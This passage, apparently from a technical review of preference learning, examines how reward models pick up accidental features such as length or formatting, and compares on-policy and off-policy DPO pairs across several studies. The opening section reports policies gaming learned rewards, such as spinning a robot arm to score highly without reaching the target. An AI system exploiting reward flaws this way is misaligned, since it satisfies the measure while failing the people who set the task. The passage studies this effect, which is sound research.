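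Researchers can check this more directly in simulated robot tasks, where they know the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 error-free comparisons of robot movements. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
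|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so a spoon farther back was usually closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore favored moving the spoon back even after it had passed the patient's head. In the reaching task, good movements in the data were slightly faster than bad ones. The policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning it at speeds that never occurred in the training data. The learned reward scored this spinning at 45 and successful reaching at 3.4.

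These failures occurred without label errors, but errors made them worse. When Tien and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, test accuracy stayed high while the policies' performance dropped sharply. When they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that the worse movement was sometimes labeled as better, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was far worse.

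Small networks that read joint angles and speeds differ greatly from a language model that reads text. The LLaMA experiment is closer, but it used a model that was weak even in 2023. Neither result shows what flip rate would be safe or dangerous for a reward model built today. They do show that high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in reinforcement learning, where policies became less stable late in training if their reward models had been trained on uncorrected labels.

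### When length decides a close call

Annotators who can't tell which of two responses is better may pick the longer one, or the one with a neat list, instead of choosing at random. Suppose response A is shorter than B but slightly better, so careful annotators prefer it 55% of the time. If 20% of the labels come from people who choose at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 54% of the time. If that 20% come from people who always choose the longer response, A wins only 44% of the time. The labels then favor the worse response, and collecting more of them would increase confidence in the wrong result.

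This reversal happens whenever careful annotators prefer the shorter response less than 62.5% of the time. When p = 0.9, A would still win 72% of the time, so the preference is not reversed. The habit therefore reverses preferences only on close pairs, and sampling twice from one model tends to produce many of those. One of the two samples is nearly always longer, so the habit can affect nearly all of these pairs.

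In Dubois and colleagues' study, annotators preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how strong such habits are. Some pairs differed only in punctuation. Annotators marked one response as "slightly better" in about 18% of pairs, but the researchers trained on these labels exactly as on the rest. After reinforcement learning on simulated labels, the average response grew from 278 characters to about 640.

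Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the effect of response length through reward model and policy training. Their three datasets were human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack), and automatically labeled dialogue (RLCD). For each dataset, they trained a reward model, scored eight responses to each prompt, and calculated the correlation between score and length. They then trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

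| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Longer response gets the higher score (estimate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The third row converts the correlations to the same scale as the labels, assuming that scores and lengths are normally distributed. Labels that mildly favored longer responses produced reward models that favored them much more strongly.

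A reward model can turn a slight tendency among annotators into a fixed rule even if it fits the labels perfectly. If length is the only feature it can detect and longer responses win 55.7% of the time, the correct fit gives the longer response a score 0.23 higher in every pair. Anyone who keeps the top-scoring response will then get the longest one every time.

The last row compares responses of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost none of the gain in reward remained when length was held constant. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred this policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with the ordinary reward models, the rates were 58%, 58% and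 63%.

The simulated judges also prefer long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses produced longer text than training on the length-only reward did, yet judges preferred it to the starting model's output only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have changed the content as well, perhaps by making answers more descriptive. Longer answers also often contain more information, so preferring them is not always an error.

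Balancing the labels by length did not always remove the reward model's length bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The original WebGPT reward model had apparently learned little besides length, although the smaller dataset may explain some of the drop.

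They also looked at the pairs on which a reward model was confident and wrong. In the great majority, the model had favored the longer response. This casts doubt on flipping labels that reward models strongly reject. Some of those labels may be real mistakes, like "That's a tough one", but others may record a person's considered choice of a shorter answer. Flipping those would strengthen the reward model's preference for length.

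### Finding other accidental features

Length is easy to count, so researchers have studied it most. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find features that nobody thought to look for. The method subtracts the embedding of one response in a pair from the embedding of the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

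The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a correct answer. The features recovered, on average, 67% of the advantage over chance that an ordinary reward model achieves. Some of the features were:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
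| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang and informal language | +7 |

These are correlations, so a feature may only accompany what people cared about. A reward model can still learn the correlation. In Anthropic's data, annotators may have disliked uncertainty because the user wanted an answer and a good one was available. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize hedging even on questions where doubt is justified.

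The penalty on sustainability is the clearest example of an accidental difference. Three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so annotators were apparently rejecting advice they hadn't asked for. The researchers warn that a reward model could also penalize sustainability when a user does ask about it, but they don't report observing this.

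That dataset contains responses deliberately varied to improve coverage, so the accidental difference is a side effect of that method. PRISM's independently sampled responses differed more in style, tone and willingness to answer, so the sampling method also affects which accidental features a dataset can contain.

The datasets also contradict each other. Jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in Anthropic's data. A developer who combines such datasets trains one reward model on conflicting preferences, even if every annotator was consistent.

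### Errors that more data can fix

A final experiment by Movva and colleagues shows how much a consistent pattern in the data can affect a reward model. Visitors to LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of harmful content. A reward model trained on their votes chose the safe response in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly. The score rose to 46.2%, and performance on other tests did not change measurably. The voters may have meant every vote, and the pattern wasn't an accident of sampling, but a reward model would learn an accidental pattern in the same way.

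In the tests by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, flipping 30% of all labels at random usually reduced the reward model's accuracy by less than a tenth. Random errors weaken everything the model learns a little, and more labels can make up for this. But when errors are tied to one feature, the model learns to reward or penalize that feature, and more labels of the same kind reinforce the mistake.

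Near-ties can produce random or systematic errors. If annotators choose at random when two responses are equally good, those labels are wasted, and the chance patterns they leave matter only when the dataset is small or the optimization is strong. But if annotators fall back on length, format or tone, the reward model learns from these pairs to reward those features even when they don't make a response better.

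One way to tell noise from a real pattern is to check whether a model can predict the supposed errors on new pairs, since random flips are unpredictable. Wang and colleagues report that their uncorrected reward model matched the original labels on held-out pairs better than the corrected versions did, and they describe this as overfitting to noise. But learning from purely random errors would not have helped on new pairs, so at least some of the labels they corrected must follow a pattern. That pattern could be a common bias or a real preference that the correction removed.

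## What do comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data show?

The source of the responses determines which differences a preference dataset can contain, so it should affect what a policy learns from the data. Since 2024, several groups have compared training a policy on its own responses with training it on other models' responses. Training on its own responses often works better, but not always, and most of these experiments changed more than the source of the responses.

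In most of these comparisons, "on-policy" means that the researchers sampled responses from the policy once, before training. The policy changes as it learns, so those responses gradually become off-policy. Online training avoids this by sampling new responses throughout.

### The 2024 arguments for on-policy data

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that methods generally did better if they sampled from the policy, or if they pushed down the probability of bad responses, than if they only imitated good responses from a fixed dataset. Their explanation is that imitation spreads probability over everything in the data, while the other methods are "mode-seeking", meaning that they quickly take probability away from some responses and concentrate it on others.

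Suppose a policy gives answer A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and C is the best. If training lowers A's score by 2, A falls to 55%, but B rises to 41% and C only to 4.5%, because the softmax divides the freed probability in proportion to what B and C already had. A policy that keeps sampling will now produce B often, and a labeler can reject it in the next round. A fixed dataset may contain no comparisons with B. A policy's own samples can therefore be useful even when they are poor, because they contain the mistakes it currently makes.

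*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online training with training on a fixed dataset. Online training did better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the gap, which persisted with different loss functions and larger policies. Policies trained on fixed data were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. Training a policy to rank responses it would never write may do little to improve its own responses.

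Neither mechanism requires both responses in a pair to come from the same model. A pair with one response from the policy and one from another source could still correct the policy's current mistakes.

### Huang and Goyal's experiment

Huang and Goyal started from a different idea, that a pair teaches most when its responses differ in quality and in little else. Their measure of this is the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

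DCRM = (sigmoid(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1)

Here r_Δ is the reward margin. The edit distance e_Δ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the policy gives the two responses before training. For example, a pair with a margin of 1, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 20 has a DCRM of 0.0019. A pair with the same margin but an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100 has a DCRM of 0.0005.

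They used DPO to train three small chat models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, on responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A single reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the margins and all the labels except those set by a fixed rule. The table describes the pairs used to train LLaMA-2-7B. For readability, it shows the margin multiplied by 100 and DCRM multiplied by 100,000.

| Source of the pairs | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin | DCRM |
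|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B itself | 427 | 32 | 2.82 | 4.54 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 427 | 74 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 92 | 1.70 | 2.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 526 | 159 | 2.13 | 1.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, judged | 542 | 226 | 2.03 | 1.13 |
| The same responses, Gemma-2-9B always chosen | 542 | 226 | 1.02 | 0.43 |

The policy's own pairs have by far the highest DCRM. The fixed rule halves the reward margin because pairs that the reward model ranks in the opposite order count as negative.

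DCRM favors short responses because edit distance, which tends to grow with length, makes up most of its denominator. Pairs of nearly identical texts also have a large effect on the average. Putting the averages for LLaMA-2-7B's own pairs into the formula gives 1.5 on the table's scale, compared with the reported 4.54, so a minority of very close pairs probably accounts for much of the reported value.

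The main benchmark was AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. A judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins after a correction for length.

| Training pairs | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.57 | 14.15 | 16.07 |
| The policy's own | 22.36 | 22.80 | 27.03 |
| LLaMA-3-8B's | 19.59 | 27.81 | 25.49 |
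| Gemma-2-9B's | 15.89 | 24.57 | 25.13 |
| Mistral-7B's | 15.49 | 19.43 | 22.96 |
| Cross-model, judged | 14.13 | 20.01 | 22.36 |

The cross-model pairs combine Gemma-2-9B with Mistral-7B, except that the pairs for the Gemma-2B policy use LLaMA-3-8B instead of Gemma-2-9B. Pairs labeled by the fixed rule did even worse, though their score for LLaMA-3.2-1B is uncertain because it is 10.31 in the main results and 17.79 in the appendix.

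LLaMA-2-7B gained almost 10 points from its own pairs and less than 2 from cross-model pairs. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, however, Gemma-2-9B's pairs did slightly better than its own, and LLaMA-3-8B's did 5 points better. With 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so the result for Gemma-2-9B could be chance, but a gap of 5 points is less likely to be. Huang and Goyal suggest that Gemma-2-9B's pairs worked well because LLaMA-3.2-1B gives the two responses similar probabilities, with a difference of 85, compared with 120 for its own pairs. DCRM as a whole wrongly predicts that LLaMA-3.2-1B's own pairs would work better, since they score more than twice as high on it as Gemma-2-9B's.

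The advantage also depends on the test. On MT-Bench, LLaMA-2-7B scored 5.55 out of 10 after training on its own pairs and 5.52 after training on cross-model pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on its own pairs lowered its accuracy from 23.3% to 21.5%, while training on cross-model pairs lowered it to 22.2%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark judged by a language model, it scored 16.67 with its own pairs and 10.55 with cross-model pairs.

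### How much of the gap comes from selection

In this experiment, each same-model pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, whereas each cross-model pair was simply one response from each model.

If rewards follow a bell curve, selecting the best and worst of five samples about doubles the average margin, from 1.13 standard deviations for two random samples to 2.33. Without selection, the average margin of LLaMA-2-7B's own pairs would fall from 2.82 to about 1.4, below the 2.03 of the cross-model pairs. The chosen responses would also be worse, because the best of five samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two.

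Huang and Goyal acknowledge the problem and report a fairer baseline in their appendix. They drew five responses from each of the two models and picked the pair with the widest reward margin, provided its responses came from different models. The next table compares this baseline with the average score from training on same-model pairs from each of the two models.

| Policy | Same-model pairs, average of the two sources | Cross-model, no selection | Cross-model, widest margin |
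|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15.7 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 24.2 | 22.4 | 24.4 |

With selection, the disadvantage of cross-model pairs almost disappears for all three policies. The new baseline slightly favors these pairs because it selects from ten responses instead of five. Still, the data gives little reason to think that two responses from the same outside model make a better pair than two from different outside models.

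When trained on pairs it generated itself, LLaMA-2-7B scored 22.36, 6 points above the fairer cross-model baseline. The advantage was 2.6 points for Gemma-2B and only about 1 point for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which scored higher with pairs from two other models than with its own. The experiment therefore supports on-policy data more than it supports same-model data.

### Choosing better pairs from existing responses

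Across all their training sets, Huang and Goyal found a correlation of 0.59 between a dataset's average DCRM and the improvement in AlpacaEval score, so DCRM accounts for about a third of the variance. The log-probability difference alone correlates nearly as strongly (−0.55), followed by edit distance (−0.51) and the reward margin (0.43). The correlation with DCRM was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench. The training sets are not independent, because they share prompts and often responses. The sets with the highest DCRM also tend to come from the policy itself, so DCRM may partly measure whether data is on-policy.

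A better test is to change DCRM while keeping the pool of responses fixed. The researchers did this with a method they call best-of-N² pairing. It selects the pair with the highest DCRM from all possible pairs in the pool, instead of pairing the best response with the worst.

| Policy and pool of responses | Widest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, its own | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B's | 15.49 | 17.42 |
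| LLaMA-2-7B, cross-model | 16.20 | 16.82 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, its own | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B's | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, cross-model | 21.72 | 24.53 |
| Gemma-2B, its own | 27.03 | 28.08 |
| Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B's | 22.96 | 26.71 |
| Gemma-2B, cross-model | 24.41 | 26.14 |

All nine scores went up, though several gains are within the margin of error. The responses already existed, so a better source can't explain the gains. Accepting a slightly smaller reward margin for more similar responses seems to help. However, similarity isn't useful by itself. Picking LLaMA-2-7B's most similar pairs and ignoring the reward margin lowered the score to 14.81. Removing edit distance from the DCRM formula raised it to 24.04, so the exact form of DCRM probably matters less than the general idea.

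After this pairing, cross-model data was only 0.2 points behind LLaMA-3.2-1B's own data and 2 points behind Gemma-2B's. For LLaMA-2-7B the gap was still more than 5 points.

### When other models' responses work better

Those three policies were all finished chat models. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested models at an earlier stage of training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 had only been trained to imitate example conversations. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with the preference pairs in each round coming either from the current policy or from UltraFeedback. The scores are again length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

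| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own | Own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3-8B always gained more from its own responses. In the first round, Zephyr-7B gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses, but after that its own responses helped far more. Phi-2 hardly changed under any condition, and most of its differences are too small to interpret.

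Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely produces good responses and needs varied data to learn what people prefer. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can often produce itself.

They determine which stage a policy is in by having a preference model compare two of the policy's responses to each prompt with two from the dataset. They recommend on-policy data if the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons. The starting models' win rates were 62% for Llama-3-8B, 40% for Zephyr-7B and 23% for Phi-2. The paper defines its score as the dataset's share of wins, but its numbers and conclusions only make sense as the policy's share. Across these and two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the rule picked the better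 data source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr-7B after one round of training on its own responses. The 15 cases come from only five models, and some of the differences between data sources are under a point.

The test measures whether the policy already writes better responses than those in the dataset, so the word "stage" is slightly misleading. As Sun and colleagues note, the same policy can be in the first stage relative to one dataset and the second relative to another. Llama-3-8B might return to the first stage if a developer replaced UltraFeedback with stronger responses.

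Selection is uneven here as well, but this time it favors the off-policy data. Each on-policy pair was two samples taken without any selection. Each UltraFeedback pair combined the response GPT-4 scored highest out of four with a random one of the other three, and a smaller preference model then relabeled the pair. This selection may explain some of Zephyr-7B's large first gain, but it can't explain why the advantage reversed in the second round, since the UltraFeedback pairs were selected the same way in both rounds.

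Another experiment separates on-policy data from same-model data. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on pairs in which Llama-3-8B wrote both responses, again as two plain samples.

| Pairs | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B's | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr-7B's own | 5.58 | 12.51 |

In the first round, Zephyr-7B learned as much from its own weak responses as from those of Llama-3-8B, a much stronger model. In the second, its own responses gave it 4 points more than Llama-3-8B's did. This second result is the best evidence in the study that on-policy data has an advantage of its own, because both sets used unselected pairs of responses from the same model, and Llama-3-8B still had the higher AlpacaEval score. UltraFeedback's low figure in the second round is harder to interpret, because the policy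 appears to have already trained on those pairs, while the other two sets were new.

Sun and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's early success to its diversity, which they measure by the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. This is nearly the same as p_Δ, which Huang and Goyal treat as noise. The two findings may be compatible if a weak policy benefits from large, obvious differences and a finished chat model needs finer ones. But UltraFeedback's pairs probably also differ more in quality than two samples from one model do, so the benefit may come from the quality gap rather than diversity.

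### The quality of the chosen response

If a policy's own responses are poor, the ones marked as chosen will be poor too. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most for DPO and that the rejected response matters much less. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had only learned from examples, on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, drawn from various models, and the researchers varied which two they paired. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval.

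| Chosen and rejected | Average reward, chosen | Average reward, rejected | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | −0.9 | −8.5 | 36.5 |
| Best and second-worst | −0.9 | −4.9 | 34.5 |
| Best and second-best | −0.9 | −3.2 | 33.6 |
| Second-best and worst | −3.2 | −8.5 | 30.9 |
| Second-worst and worst | −4.9 | −8.5 | 25.8 |

Using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered the score by 3 points, although it shrank the reward margin by more than two thirds. Using the second-worst response instead of the best as the chosen one lowered the score by almost 11 points. The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. Their margins are nearly equal, at 4.0 and 3.6, but the pairs with better responses led to a score 8.7 points higher. In another test, cutting the margin from 3.5 to 1.9 while keeping the chosen responses identical lowered the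 score only from 33.0 to 31.6.

This helps to explain why off-policy data works for a weak policy, since the chosen responses are better than those the policy could write. It doesn't explain why Zephyr-7B learned no more from Llama-3-8B's responses than from its own. The reason may be that when one model writes both responses and nobody selects extremes, the chosen and rejected responses come from very similar distributions. The DPO solution that Pan and colleagues derived depends on the ratio between those distributions, so high quality shared by both cancels out. Pan and colleagues always paired responses from different ranks, which gave the policy a consistent difference to learn from. Good chosen responses probably help only if the rejected ones are recognizably different.

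Pan and colleagues also studied online training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. They show that for small β this is almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. At small β, DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight. The effects of lowering the probabilities of the rejected responses then cancel on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering one raises the others. This leaves only the effect of raising the probabilities of the chosen responses. In the experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 and plain imitation scored 35.8.

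The cancellation applies only to fresh, random samples. In a separate test, the researchers replaced some of the rejected responses in a fixed dataset with responses from the policy, selected by reward score. The chosen responses and the average reward of the rejected ones stayed the same. With 10% on-policy data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and with 20% it was 39.2. When the chosen responses were worse, 10% on-policy data raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by about one point, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two.

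These mixed pairs were cross-model, with the chosen response from elsewhere and the rejected one from the policy. The gain fits Tajwar and colleagues' argument that a policy should learn from its own mistakes, and it didn't require the policy to write both responses. Surprisingly, though, 10% of the data made such a large difference and the next 10% made none.

### A policy's own responses or a smaller model's

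*CroCo* directly compares on-policy and off-policy pairs selected in the same way. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B either on its own responses or on responses from the smaller aya-3B. For each prompt, they drew 64 responses and used the one with the highest reward as chosen and one with a reward about two standard deviations below the average as rejected. They trained on seven languages together and tested the model on reading, reasoning and knowledge in each.

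| Language | Change with own responses | Change with aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

EuroLLM-9B's own responses did better in five of the seven languages, but the average gains were only 0.4 and 0.2 points. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the data matters, specifically whether the policy wrote it, rather than its quality. The experiment can't establish this, because aya-3B is a third of the size and its responses received lower rewards. The researchers also sampled aya-3B at temperature 0.1 instead of 0.7, which probably made its 64 responses to each prompt more alike and narrowed the gap between the chosen and rejected ones.

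The same researchers tried online training on the Danish tasks, generating new responses throughout. The resulting model scored within 0.2 points of the starting model, while training on responses sampled beforehand raised the score by about 0.6 points. The online version drew only 16 responses per prompt, so this isn't a fair test of using fresh responses either. The researchers suspect that constantly optimizing against an outside reward model exaggerates that model's biases.

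### What a clean test would hold fixed

The next table shows what differed in each comparison besides whether the policy wrote the responses.

| Comparison | Both responses from one model? | Selection | Quality of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Goyal: own or cross-model pairs | Own pairs only | Best and worst of five for own pairs, none for the others | Differed |
| Sun and colleagues: own or UltraFeedback pairs | Own pairs only | None for own pairs, best of four for the others | Differed |
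| Sun and colleagues: own or Llama-3-8B's pairs | Both | None | Differed |
| Pan and colleagues: own or other rejected responses | Mostly neither | By reward score | Similar average reward |
| *CroCo*: own or aya-3B's pairs | Both | The same rule for both | Differed |

Each comparison used one reward or preference model to label both kinds of pairs, which is a strength. The labels may still differ in accuracy between the two kinds, because two plain samples from one model are often close in quality. None of these studies measured the label noise in each dataset.

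To separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of quality, researchers could take two models, P and Q, and train each on both models' pairs. The prompts, number of samples, temperature, selection rule and labeler would all stay the same. The on-policy advantage is then

½ × [(P trained on P − P trained on Q) + (Q trained on Q − Q trained on P)]

where each term is the gain in score. If Q simply writes better responses, that raises the results of both models trained on Q's data, and the two effects cancel, provided that P and Q benefit equally from better responses. Sun and colleagues ran three of the four combinations but did not train Llama-3-8B on Zephyr-7B's responses. *CroCo* also includes three of the four and lacks aya-3B trained on EuroLLM-9B's responses.

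A different test would show whether it matters that one model wrote both responses in a pair. For every prompt, researchers could draw two responses from P and two from Q, then train P separately on two datasets built from them. One dataset pairs responses from the same model, and the other pairs each of P's responses with one of Q's. Both contain the same text and the same share of on-policy responses, so quality and distance from the policy can't explain a difference in results. The reward margins would probably still differ, so a further comparison, limited to pairs with similar margins, would show whether the margins are the cause.

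Either test would need several training runs per condition. The gaps in *CroCo* are mostly below one point, and the choice of prompts alone can throw a single AlpacaEval score off by more than that.

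## Do differences between models teach more than differences between samples?

A cross-model pair combines the average gap between its two models (the generator-level difference) with the gap in quality between its two responses (the sample-level difference). Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Decomposing the Delta*. A developer sets the generator-level difference by choosing the two models, before anyone reads a response.

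Two samples from one model have the same generator, so anything the policy learns from them about which responses are better must come from the labels.

### What random labels teach

At the first step of DPO every pair has the same weight, and each pair moves the policy's weights in the direction

(β/2) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. If one model wrote both responses and the label doesn't depend on their content, the chosen and rejected responses are exchangeable. Their gradients then have the same average, so the expected update is zero, whether or not that model is the policy.

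Any particular batch still moves the policy, because the two gradients in a pair seldom cancel exactly. For a policy whose only adjustable weight is its log-odds of hedging, the bracket above equals +1 if only the chosen response hedges, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. To show how far the policy moves, the table gives the bracket's average for three datasets of 1,000 pairs.

| Responses | Label | Average push toward hedging | Standard deviation |
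|---|---|---|---|
| Two from a model that hedges 60% of the time | Coin toss | 0 | 0.022 |
| Two from the same model | A labeler who picks the hedged response 75% of the time when only one hedges | 0.24 | 0.021 |
| One from a 70% model, one from a 60% model | The 70% model always wins | 0.10 | 0.021 |

Random labels add variance but no direction. In the last row the policy gets a direction even though nobody read the responses.

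That row also shows how a policy could move beyond both of the models it learns from. Suppose the policy hedges 90% of the time. Training it to imitate the chosen responses would lower its rate toward 70%, but the preference pairs still push the rate up by the same 0.10, because the policy's own rate appears in both gradients and cancels.

After the first step, pairs have different weights. If the implied rewards of two responses differ by 1, the pair has a weight of 0.73 when its label contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.27 when it agrees. Random labels on fresh pairs therefore pull the policy back toward the reference model. With repeated passes over a fixed dataset, the policy may memorize the random labels instead.

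### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can improve by training on responses no better than its own, as long as each chosen response is better than the rejected one. They noticed the effect after filtering UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training Llama to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 59.0.

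They then tested the idea on bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with an exact number of headings, and a program checked the number. They trained the same model on these responses, then gave it new prompts that requested bold sections without specifying a number.

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
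| Imitating responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

When both responses had three sections, the label was unrelated to the number of sections, and the average hardly changed. When the numbers differed, the average rose or fell depending on which response was preferred. One model wrote all the responses, but the difference in the number of sections came from different instructions, so a response with three sections and one with two were not exchangeable samples.

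An average of 81 bold sections is not an improvement by ordinary standards. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. The model learned from the pairs that more bold sections are better, but the pairs didn't show how many would be too many.

The next experiment was on general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. The larger model then trained on these answers.

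| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own preferred to the weaker model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the weaker model's preferred to its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is too small to prove much. Half of it comes from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the 0.6-point gain in programming equals about one problem out of 164. The researchers also tried eight combinations of settings and chose the best by GSM8K alone, so the other seven tests are a fairer check. The reversed labels are better evidence, because both DPO runs used the same text and their scores differed by 1.1 points in the predicted direction.

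Even a difference of 1.1 points might disappear if the training were repeated. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained models on pairs of this kind with three random seeds. On MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several searches, scores varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between seeds. An average over eight benchmarks should vary less, but how much less is unknown.

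### Matching the Tülu 3 recipe

A larger experiment supports the hypothesis more strongly. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for training chat models, in which GPT-4o scores responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues kept its prompts and its starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They replaced the responses with those of two small models and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred.

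| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

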